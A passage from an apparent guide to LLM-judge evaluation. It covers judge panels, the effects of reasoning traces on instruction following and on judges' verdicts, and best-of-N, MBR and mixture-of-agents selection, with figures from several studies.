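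For a new task without labels, using three judges of similar strength is a reasonable precaution against picking a bad one. Most of the benefit comes from the first few judges, so there is little reason to pay for nine. Once a tester has enough labels to compare judges, the best single judge may be cheaper and more accurate than a panel. The tester can also use the labels to check whether a panel improves on that judge.

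A panel also dilutes a judge's bias towards its own company's models. On one of the question sets in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, each model that also served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself. If one of three judges adds nine points to its own company's models and the other two are neutral, the average rises by only three points.

If all three judges favour their own companies equally, each of those companies still gains three points over a company with no judge on the panel. Averaging also keeps any preference the judges share. All five of Han and Kim's judges rated Mistral's and Alibaba's systems lower than human voters did, so a panel of all five would have too.

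The voting rule affects how much one bad judge can distort the panel's score. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that a single faulty judge can bias a plain average without limit. A fixed scale limits the bias, but it can still be large. If two judges give an answer 10 out of 10 and a third wrongly refuses to grade it and returns a 1, the average is 7, while the median is still 10. The median protects against one judge's error, but not against a mistake shared by most of the panel.

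## Chain of thought in the model being judged

When the evaluated system reasons before it answers, its answer may change, and the judge may see the reasoning too.

Testers can control a model's reasoning in three ways. They can ask for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, and the model then writes it as ordinary text in its response, where the judge sees it unless the testers cut it out. They can turn on a thinking mode, which puts the reasoning trace between special markers or in a separate field, so the judge normally receives only the final answer. With many models, they can also change how much the model reasons by choosing an effort level, such as low, medium or high, or by setting a thinking budget, which limits the number of tokens in the trace. The trace stays separate from the answer under these settings too.

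### Asking for reasoning in the prompt

*When Thinking Fails* compared models' direct responses with their responses to a prompt that asked them to think through the constraints step by step and then answer. The request for reasoning lowered the scores of 13 out of 14 models on IFEval, where programs check simple requirements, and of every model on ComplexBench, where requirements can depend on each other. The scores are the average share of requirements met:

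| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, with reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also has a thinking mode. With it on, the model scored 90.2% on IFEval, 0.4 points lower than when it answered directly. Prompted reasoning lowered the score by the same amount. On ComplexBench, thinking mode lowered the score by 0.8 points, while prompted reasoning lowered it by 2.8.

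Scoring errors may account for some of the losses. One task asked for a haiku in Italian with at least four n's and no commas. Claude's haiku met every requirement, but the study counted it as a failure because the reasoning before it contained commas, even though the study describes its scores as based on the answer alone. It is unclear how many other results have this problem.

### Which requirements gain and which lose

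The researchers also read all 541 IFEval samples and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench, and found four common patterns. Reasoning helped with formats, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording rules, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned the content but neglected a simple rule, such as a word limit, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a text that had to be entirely in another language.

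Some of these failures are debatable. One request for a hotel advertisement banned commas but also told the model to first repeat the whole request, whose last sentence contained a comma. Without reasoning, Claude left out that sentence and passed. With reasoning, it copied the sentence and failed, although this response was more faithful to the instruction to repeat the request.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, made a cleaner comparison by running five Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on the IFEval prompts with thinking on and off. Each model used the same weights and task prompts in both modes, and the scoring excluded the thinking trace.

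With thinking on, the share of IFEval prompts on which a model met every requirement fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points. These are net changes, and the result changed on many more prompts. The 14-billion-parameter model went from failing to passing on about 26 of the 541 prompts and from passing to failing on about 29. Even for the smallest model, which had the largest drop, the counts were about 45 and 64, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Three of four Hunyuan models, from Tencent, gained 1.5 to 3.3 points, and the fourth didn't change. Thinking therefore has a small effect on the overall score, and the direction depends on the model family.

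The effect on particular types of requirement was larger. Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 types into three groups. The table shows how many percentage points thinking added to the share of requirements met:

| Group | Examples | Qwen3 | Qwen3, answers of similar length | Four Hunyuan models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Word counts, letter counts, number of highlighted sections | +5.3 | +3.6 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
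| Precision | No commas, all lower case, an exact closing phrase | −8.5 | −1.8 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Neutral | JSON, forbidden words, number of paragraphs | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Senthil Kumar chose the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results and made "precision" the group for types that consistently got worse, so the Qwen3 figures were bound to show this split. The Hunyuan results are better evidence because the groups were already fixed. All four models gained on planning and lost on precision.

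Part of the loss on precision comes from longer answers, which give a model more chances to include a comma by mistake. When the answers with and without thinking differed in length by no more than 20%, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to 1.8. This comparison covers only 43% of the cases and leaves out those where thinking changed the length most, so it may understate the harm.

Senthil Kumar's results contradict *When Thinking Fails* on three kinds of instruction. That paper lists surrounding quotation marks and exact closing phrases among the things reasoning helps with, and word limits among the things it harms. The two studies agree about counting letters. Senthil Kumar's counts over a whole benchmark are stronger evidence than selected examples, but they come from smaller models than Claude.

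Thinking can also reduce precision in newer models. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on exact character tasks. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B correctly judged whether a string was a palindrome 95.2% of the time without thinking and 88.6% with it. For Gemma 4 31B, thinking made almost no difference on the easier tasks.

Thinking can help a model on one benchmark and hurt it on another. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B lost 2.4 points on IFEval but gained about ten on the complex requests in Yoon and colleagues' less controlled comparison. Those requests may involve more planning.

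### Attention, distance and reminders

One explanation for the losses is that reasoning draws a model's attention away from the instruction. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens as it writes the next one. *When Thinking Fails* measured how much of this weight went to the words in the prompt that state a constraint. If C is the set of those tokens, and a_j is the weight on token j at layer l and step t, constraint attention is

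$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

The researchers averaged this over the answer, excluding the reasoning trace. The average was usually lower after reasoning, and it dropped more when reasoning had made the answer worse.

The published measurements come from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Some drop in attention to the constraint is likely because attention weights add up to one, and a trace adds hundreds of tokens that share them. The model may also attend to a restatement of the constraint in its trace, which this measure wouldn't count.

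Senthil Kumar's data suggest that forgetting the rule isn't the whole problem. A program scored how closely each trace matched the requirement. For planning requirements, this score had almost no correlation with success (0.02). The average score was highest in the 39 cases where the model passed without thinking and failed with it, so in those cases the model had probably considered the rule and still broken it.

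Senthil Kumar also recorded a model's internal activity as it read the prompt in the mode that passed (thinking on or off), then copied parts of that activity into the mode that failed. At least one copy fixed the failure in 52% of 156 precision cases, where the model had failed with thinking on, but in only 31% of 59 planning cases, where it had failed with thinking off. The planning gains from thinking may therefore depend more on the reasoning trace itself.

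A long trace also puts more text between the instruction and the answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 maths problems with one to three added requirements, such as answering in Chinese. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements on only 50.7% of the problems. In the three models whose traces the paper analysed by length, longer traces went with lower scores. But models also met fewer requirements on harder problems, which tend to need longer traces, so length may not be the cause.

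Fu and colleagues therefore changed the length of the reasoning directly. They kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, and its compliance fell steadily. They also trained that model with different limits on response length. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens increased its average score on separate maths tests from 28.7% to 39.8%, but reduced the share of problems on which it met all the requirements from 19.1% to 14.3%.

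Outside maths, the evidence that longer reasoning reduces compliance is weak. *When Thinking Fails* found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance. Senthil Kumar found only weak correlations, and longer traces were associated with slightly more success on precision requirements. Forcing a model to keep reasoning after it has finished is also different from letting it reason for as long as it needs.

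Reminders inside the reasoning trace can help a model follow instructions. When Fu and colleagues repeated the requirements at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B met all of them on 59.3% of problems instead of 43.8%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a similar method that starts the trace with a first-person reminder. It raised the accuracy of four open models on IFEval by 3.0 to 6.7 points.

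In tests of that method, a reminder at the start of the trace worked better than one at the end or at transitions within it. If distance were the main problem, a reminder just before the answer should have helped most. Much of the benefit may come from stating the requirement twice. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the reminder in the trace was only 1.9 points better than a reminder in the prompt.

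### Reasoning only when it helps

*When Thinking Fails* also tested selective reasoning. For each model, the researchers trained a classifier on half of the tasks to predict whether reasoning would help with a particular instruction, then tested it on the other half.

The classifier raised Llama 3 8B's IFEval score to 69.7%, from 59.0% when the model always reasoned, but the model scored 75.2% with no reasoning. Of the 13 models in the results table, 10 scored higher on IFEval with no reasoning than with the classifier. The comparison is slightly uneven because the classifier's score covers only half of the tasks. On ComplexBench, the two options scored about the same.

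Letting the model decide whether to reason worked less well on IFEval, because models often reasoned when they didn't need to. Asking the model to check its answer against the constraints, and revise it if necessary, worked better for strong models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 92.1% and DeepSeek-V3 reached 88.3%, both higher than when they answered directly. But this method requires a second response, and it lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench.

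### Unusual and conflicting instructions

The benefit of thinking is clearer when an instruction goes against a model's habits. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 such tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. One task is to give ten fitness tips without using a list or separate paragraphs. Another is to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right. Model judges graded the responses and, after tuning, matched expert scores 98% of the time.

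These are some of the scores for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that thinks and one that answers directly:

| Tasks | Direct version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| All, English | 40.3 | 54.2 |
| All, Chinese | 43.3 | 70.6 |
| Deliberately wrong answers, English | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| Code without comments, English | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Flawed questions, English | 34.8 | 5.9 |

The two versions may differ in training as well as in whether they use chain of thought. However, ByteDance's Doubao model also scored higher with thinking on than off.

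The flawed questions are an exception, as the thinking version did much worse on them in both languages. In one example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose how many they assemble in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so a good response points out that none of them is right. The thinking version may have done worse because its training had rewarded finding an answer to problems that always had one, but *Inverse IFEval* doesn't test that explanation.

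More reasoning effort can also help when instructions conflict. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models have to work out which of several instructions takes priority. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 15.5% with no reasoning effort to 60.9% at high effort. Two Claude models did worse at low effort than with none, but recovered at medium and high effort.

The dip probably occurs because Claude reasons in its visible response when thinking is off, but moves that reasoning into the trace at low effort. For these models, changing the setting from "none" to "low" therefore replaces one kind of reasoning with another. A judge that reads the responses would see reasoning only when thinking is off.

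Longer reasoning traces didn't make one model better than another. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 reasoned most briefly and ranked first. Large Qwen models and Kimi K2.5 rechecked every instruction several times, which added thousands of tokens without changing their final answers.

### Judged quality

An answer can meet more requirements without being better, so researchers have also studied how thinking affects quality. Senthil Kumar cites *Thinking LLMs* (2025), in which Wu and colleagues trained models to write thoughts before answering and found that this improved general instruction following.

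*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced HumorBench, which asks models to explain cartoon captions. In one cartoon, a politician tells a crowd of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." A good explanation must mention that people call politicians weasels and that the word has a double meaning here. GPT-4o checked the explanations against 499 such points.

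Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 80.4% of the points without thinking and 83.6% with a budget of 1,024 tokens. Larger budgets lowered its score, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models and Qwen Plus generally improved at higher settings. Most of Claude's traces ended well before they reached the budget, so Narad and colleagues couldn't explain the decline. Random variation may account for part of it, since the initial gain of 3.2 percentage points represents only about 16 of the 499 points.

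Thinking had a much larger effect in Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*. They gave models 155 open-ended scientific tasks, such as proposing an experiment to detect a new fundamental force. For each task, a model kept adding ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of valid ideas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas per question without thinking and between 31 and 35 with it.

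The amount of thinking allowed mattered less. Claude did best with a budget of 16,000 tokens, of which it used about 6,000. With budgets of 32,000 and 64,000, it used about 5,000 and scored slightly lower. OpenAI's o3 produced about 25 ideas at each of the low, medium and high effort settings and used a similar number of tokens each time. The budget or effort setting is therefore a poor guide to how much a model reasoned.

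The count may exaggerate the gain in quality. A model can raise its count by using its trace to discard repeated ideas before it answers. The standard for coherence was also low, at 15 out of 100, so ten mediocre ideas would score higher than five excellent ones. HumorBench measures whether a model understands a joke, and neither test measures which answers people prefer.

### When the judge sees the reasoning

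If the trace reaches the judge, it can change the verdict even when the answer stays the same. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, of which it got 116 right. Judges then marked each answer as correct or incorrect, with and without Qwen's reasoning. The table converts the published figures into shares of the wrong and the correct answers:

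| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without the trace | With it | Correct answers rejected, without the trace | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Seeing the trace led the weak judge to accept most of the wrong answers. The two strongest judges in this test, Claude and DeepSeek, found more mistakes but also rejected many more correct answers. In one case, Qwen answered that Toyota came to the United States in 1958, while the reference answer was 1957. Qwen mentioned in its trace that some sources give 1957, which could alert a careful judge to the mistake, but a trace can also contain doubts about a correct answer.

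Every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers after seeing its reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning looked plausible even when the answer was wrong.

In a further experiment, the researchers added four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the start of Qwen's reasoning and left its answers unchanged. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and the share that Qwen3-8B accepted as judge fell from 91.0% to 61.0%. The same statements had less effect at the end of the reasoning, where GPT-4o accepted 39.2% of answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 86.0%.

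These judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and all the questions had correct answers. A visible trace may affect a judge of stories or advice differently, but there is little reason to expect such a judge to be unaffected, since it has no answer key to rely on.

Whether to remove the reasoning trace is a scoring decision, and it can matter as much as the choice of judge. Suppose a user asks for an explanation in at most 50 words, and a model writes 200 words of reasoning followed by a 40-word explanation. The response passes if the tester removes the reasoning and fails otherwise. IFEval's loose accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because it removes only asterisks and the first or last line.

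Removing only part of a model's reasoning can also cause problems. Some models in HumorBench included their reasoning in the final output, so Narad and colleagues kept only the last 1,000 tokens of every output. This limits the advantage of a long trace but can leave some of the reasoning in the output. If the remaining text tries out several explanations of a joke, the grader may give credit for one that the model later rejected.

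A sensible rule is to show the judge what the user would see. If a thinking mode hides the trace, the judge should see only the final answer. If prompted reasoning appears in the response, the user has to read it, so a word limit or a ban on commas should normally apply to it too. If the tester's own prompt asked for the reasoning and the product would hide it, the tester can fairly remove it, provided they do the same for every system.

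## Selecting or merging several outputs before judging

A system can write several answers and combine them instead of reasoning longer about one. For maths problems, the usual method is a majority vote. If five attempts end in 42, 42, 42, 36 and 40, the system submits 42.

Voting works only if answers repeat. If a model writes 30 wedding toasts, no two have the same wording, so each gets one vote. Grouping the toasts by meaning doesn't help much, because two good toasts may tell different stories. Voting also can't combine the opening of one toast with the ending of another.

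*BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a biomedical question-answering contest entry that replaced majority voting with a model judge. The judge scores each candidate for correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the retrieved documents, then picks the best one or writes a new answer from several. The team switched because voting doesn't detect invented claims and because different models often use different parts of the evidence. The judge worked especially well for yes-or-no answers, names and lists, which are easier to check than free text.

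### Best-of-N and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Best-of-N requires only a way to score single answers:

1. The model writes N answers to the same instruction.
2. A selector gives each answer y a score u(y), without seeing the others.
3. The system submits the answer with the highest score.

The selector can be a model judge, a reward model or a program that checks constraints. Model judges are often better with a reference answer, but nobody has written one for a new request. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the other candidates instead:

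1. The model writes N answers, y₁ to y_N.
2. A judge scores each answer repeatedly, with a different candidate as the reference each time.
3. The system averages each answer's scores and submits the answer with the highest average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y_i, y_j)$$

The average estimates how well an answer would score if the reference were another random answer from the same model. If u is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of candidates that match, and the method becomes a majority vote. Using a judge that gives partial credit for similar content extends the vote to free text. The method needs about N² judgments, or 900 for 30 candidates, while best-of-N needs 30.

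Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Answer A suggests blotting the stain and dabbing it with cold water. Answer B adds a mild detergent. Answer C confidently recommends bleach, which damages wool. The scores here are invented:

| Answer | Score alone | With A as reference | With B as reference | With C as reference | Average with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | – | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
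| B | 4 | 5 | – | 2 | 3.5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 2 | – | 1.5 |

Best-of-N selects C because the judge overrated it, while MBR selects B. If two of the three answers had recommended bleach, MBR would probably have selected one of them, since it scores answers by their agreement with each other, whether or not the shared advice is right.

### Thirty candidates from Llama models

Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, compared these methods on five Llama models, with 30 candidates per instruction. Their selector was Prometheus 2, a small open judge that can grade with or without a reference, so the same judge served both methods. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most likely next token. GPT-4o judged the submitted answers, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates are length-controlled:

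| Method | Average change on AlpacaEval 2.0, points | Average change on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus 2 | +3.6 | +0.28 |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus 2 | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR with word overlap (ROUGE-1) | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| Longest candidate | −3.5 | −0.04 |

For comparison, moving from Llama 2 13B to the 70B model raised the AlpacaEval score by 3.8 points. Even word overlap, which doesn't take the instruction into account, helped a little, so agreement among candidates carries some information about quality.

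For Llama 2 70B, the gains levelled off at around 20 candidates. The variety of the candidates also mattered. Raising the sampling temperature above the 0.3 used in the main tests improved results at first, but results fell quickly beyond 1.0 as the candidates got worse.

Wu and colleagues found that MBR also beat best-of-N with each of the other five judges they tried. They suggest that the judges are better at comparing an answer with a reference than at grading it alone, and that averaging 30 scores reduces the effect of any single mistake. But best-of-N with Starling, a reward model of similar size to Prometheus 2, gained 0.34 on MT-Bench, slightly more than MBR with Prometheus 2. Reward models give finely graded scores, whereas Prometheus 2 has only five grades and produces many ties.

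### Moving the gain into the weights

MBR is too slow for many uses, so Wu and colleagues also trained models to write the kind of answer that MBR would select. They started with two Llama 2 models that they had trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 12 answers to each of 3,000 prompts, and MBR identified the best and worst answer to each prompt. The researchers then trained the models on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the better answer and less likely to write the worse one. They did this three times, with new prompts each time.

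These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model | Original, greedy | Original with MBR | After training on MBR pairs, greedy | After training on best-of-N pairs, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.2% | 10.0% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.2% | 13.6% | 15.3% | 12.8% |

The trained 13B model did better with one answer than the original did when MBR selected from 30 candidates, and the 7B model kept most of the gain. Training on the selected answers without the rejected ones worked much less well. The improvement was largest for writing. Performance on maths questions stayed the same for the 7B model and fell for the 13B model, probably because the training prompts contained hardly any maths.

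After such training, a developer can truthfully report that the system writes a single answer with no selection, but the selector's preferences still influence that answer because they shaped the weights.

### Merging answers with an aggregator

Selection can't produce anything better than the best candidate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, had models merge the candidates instead:

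1. Several models, the proposers, each answer the instruction.
2. Each model in the next layer reads all of these answers and writes an improved one.
3. After one or more such layers, a single aggregator merges the latest answers into the final response.

The model that merges the answers is told to assess them critically, since some may be wrong or biased, and not simply repeat them. The main version used six open models in three layers and generated 13 responses for each instruction (six, six and one). It scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o and 43.9% for its aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B, alone.

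Wang and colleagues got a clearly lower score when Qwen picked one of the proposers' answers than when it merged them. In one example, a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". The merged response combined one draft's mention that the song was a collaboration between Rob Thomas and Santana with another's mention of its 12 weeks at the top of the US chart. The AlpacaEval judge gave Qwen's own draft a 35% chance of beating the baseline and the merged response 99%, although one of the other drafts already had 99%.

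Merging tends to make answers longer, so length control matters. Wang and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as the final aggregator:

| Final aggregator | Uncorrected win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 59.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 65.7% |

Switching to GPT-4o raised the uncorrected win rate by 18.9 points but the corrected one by only 0.6. The regression therefore attributed nearly all of the improvement to length, though some of the extra text may have been useful. On FLASK, which grades skills separately, the Qwen version was more correct and complete than Qwen alone but less concise. Users also wait longer for the first word, because the aggregator can't start until the earlier layers have finished.

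### One strong model or several different ones

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the proposers need to be different models. Their method, Self-MoA, draws six answers from one strong model and merges them with the same prompt. With WizardLM-2-8x22B as the proposer and Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator, it scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% for a mixture of six models.

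Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite. In their experiment, six answers from one model led to a score of 56.7% and one answer from each of six models to 61.3%. They didn't name the single model, and Li and colleagues suspected that it was a weaker one. The original paper's own results support this. Another of its experiments tested each model as the only proposer, with Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator, and Qwen's score there was exactly 56.7%:

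| Source of the answers | Win rate alone | Win rate after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 60.6% |
| WizardLM 8x22B | 51.3% | 63.8% |
| Six different models | – | 61.3% |

WizardLM alone beat the mixture in both studies, by 2.5 points in one and 6.6 in the other. The studies disagreed about which single model to use. Llama 3 was weaker than Qwen on its own, but its outputs were better for merging.

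Li and colleagues then tested about 70 combinations of proposers and temperatures on each of three benchmarks with known answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in the proposers' average accuracy was associated with merged answers scoring 2.6 to 4.7 points higher, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for the same increase in the variety of their answers. Adding a weak model for variety can lower the merged score, because the loss in average accuracy can outweigh the benefit of variety.

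When the questions covered knowledge, code and maths, and each of three models was best at one of these, the best mixture of their outputs scored 60.0%, slightly above the 59.7% for six samples from the best all-round model. As the number of samples from one model increased from 6 to 30, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

Self-MoA depends on knowing which model is strongest. Li and colleagues chose WizardLM because it scored highest on AlpacaEval, the same test they used to measure the result. Some of Self-MoA's advantage may come from the AlpacaEval judge's bias toward WizardLM's style. A developer with a new task and no trusted labels would have to guess which model to use.

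### Newer systems and stronger selectors

Some commercial products now do this internally. Google's Deep Think mode and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, both released in 2025, explore several lines of reasoning in parallel before returning one answer.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested selection with open models in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Two small models answered 200 medical and 200 scientific questions up to 40 times each. A selector, either gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-30B, scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the larger gpt-oss-120b graded the selected ones. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 points with 40. Unlike in Wu and colleagues' experiment, the gain didn't level off at 20 candidates.

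These selectors saw a rubric written for each question, and the final grader used the same rubric. Most systems wouldn't have that rubric, and the gains should be smaller for a system that has only the user's request.

Zhang and colleagues also used the selector before an answer was complete. In beam search, the model extends several partial answers, the selector keeps the most promising, and the process repeats. With the largest budget, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the medical questions from 52.2 to as much as 66.0. On the scientific questions, beam search lowered Llama's score from 55.1 with a single ordinary answer to between 40.5 and 54.8. The selector may reject a sound answer that starts slowly, and the model can't go back to it.

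Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much of the possible gain a selector captures. The measure is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{selected}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

where Q is the average quality of the selected answer, a random candidate or the best candidate. GPT-5 scored four Llama answers to each of 5,000 Arena prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, which might look adequate. But recovery was only 21.0%, and GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

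Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. A judge can produce this kind of correlation by scoring answers to easy questions higher than answers to hard ones, even if it can't tell the four answers to the same question apart. The correlation within single prompts was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

Direct comparison helped with the ties. On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 which was better raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, though some pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad answer. But in a stricter test with four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

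Selectors differed widely on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Selector | Recovery |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.6% |

Landesberg doesn't explain how the reference scores were produced, so GPT-5.2's lead could reflect preferences similar to those behind the scores as well as better judgment. Recovery also depends on the difficulty of the candidates. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set in the main test, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the model was no better at telling the good answers apart.

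Selecting among the work of AI agents is also difficult. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on records of research agents and found them less reliable at picking a sound record over four to seven faulty ones than over a single faulty one. As on RewardBench 2, more candidates make the task harder, but the drop in reliability was largest when judges had to follow reasoning and tool use through several long records.

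### When the selector and the judge share errors

If the selector and the final judge overrate the same things, such as a confident tone, selection raises the judged score more than it raises quality.

A simple model shows by how much. For each candidate answer, let q be its true quality, c an error that the selector and the judge share, and a and b their private errors:

$$s = q + c + a \qquad\qquad j = q + c + b$$

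Here s is the selector's score and j is the judge's. All four parts are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Quality has a variance of 1, and each error has a variance of 0.5.

The selector's scores then have a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 normally distributed scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected answer has a selector score of about 2.50. Each part contributes in proportion to its variance:

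- True quality supplies half of the 2.50, or 1.25.
- The shared error supplies a quarter, or 0.62.
- The selector's private error supplies the other quarter.

The judge's score includes true quality and the error the judge shares with the selector, but not the selector's private error. The judge's private error averages zero because it didn't affect the selection. Selection therefore raises the judged score by about 1.87 and true quality by about 1.25.

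With m_N for the expected maximum of N standard normal values and σ² for the variances, the general formulas are

$$\text{true gain} = m_N\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_s} \qquad\qquad \text{judged gain} = m_N\,\frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_c^2}{\sigma_s}$$

The result depends on the final judge:

| Final judge | Judged gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shares no errors with the selector | 1.25 | 1.25 |
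| Shares half of the selector's error variance | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| Is the selector itself and repeats its scores | 2.50 | 1.25 |

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival system writes only one answer, which averages 1.5 points better in quality than the first system's single answers. The judge scores the best-of-16 system higher, 1.87 to 1.5, although the rival's answers are actually better, 1.5 to 1.25.

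In this model, the judged gain is always 1.5 times the true gain, but the difference between them grows with N, from 0.36 with four candidates to 0.62 with 16. True quality also keeps rising with N, which follows from the normal distributions and may not hold in practice. If a rare trick earns an answer a huge undeserved score, a larger N makes it more likely that a candidate contains the trick.

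Zhang and colleagues' experiment partly tests for this risk, because only one of its two selectors, gpt-oss-20b, came from the same model family as the grader. Qwen, the other selector, did better in every beam-search comparison, so a preference within the model family can't explain the gains there. Both selectors still used the grader's rubric, so they share with the grader any errors caused by what the rubric leaves out.

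*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the errors that judges share on school maths problems with an answer key. Judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families tended to accept the same wrong answers, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.38. Zhou then trained a Qwen model on its own verdicts, requiring it to answer without showing its reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Even a panel that required all three families to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. On coding and competition maths, best-of-N selection inflated judged scores in the same way without any training.

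Requiring the judge to settle on its own solution before using the candidate answer cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. This method suits questions with one right answer, as does Arena-Hard's instruction that the judge answer first.

### Checks by people and answer keys

Wu and colleagues tested their gains with four volunteers, who compared pairs of answers to AlpacaEval instructions without knowing which method had produced them. There were 60 pairs for each comparison:

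| Comparison | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBR against greedy decoding, Llama 2 70B | 18 | 32 | 10 |
| Best-of-N against greedy decoding, Llama 2 70B | 13 | 36 | 11 |
| Training on MBR pairs against the original, 13B | 28 | 26 | 6 |
| Training on best-of-N pairs against the original, 13B | 20 | 33 | 7 |

The volunteers favored the same methods as GPT-4o, but the evidence for selection alone is weak. Leaving out draws, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would happen by chance about 18% of the time, and 13 to 11 is close to even. The evidence for the trained models is much stronger, especially for the one trained on MBR pairs.

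When GPT-4o and Prometheus 2 scored the same answers from one Llama model, the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.12, which limits how much of the gains their shared preferences could explain. Selectors that agreed more with GPT-4o generally produced larger gains in GPT-4o's scores. This could be because they were better selectors or because they shared more of GPT-4o's errors.

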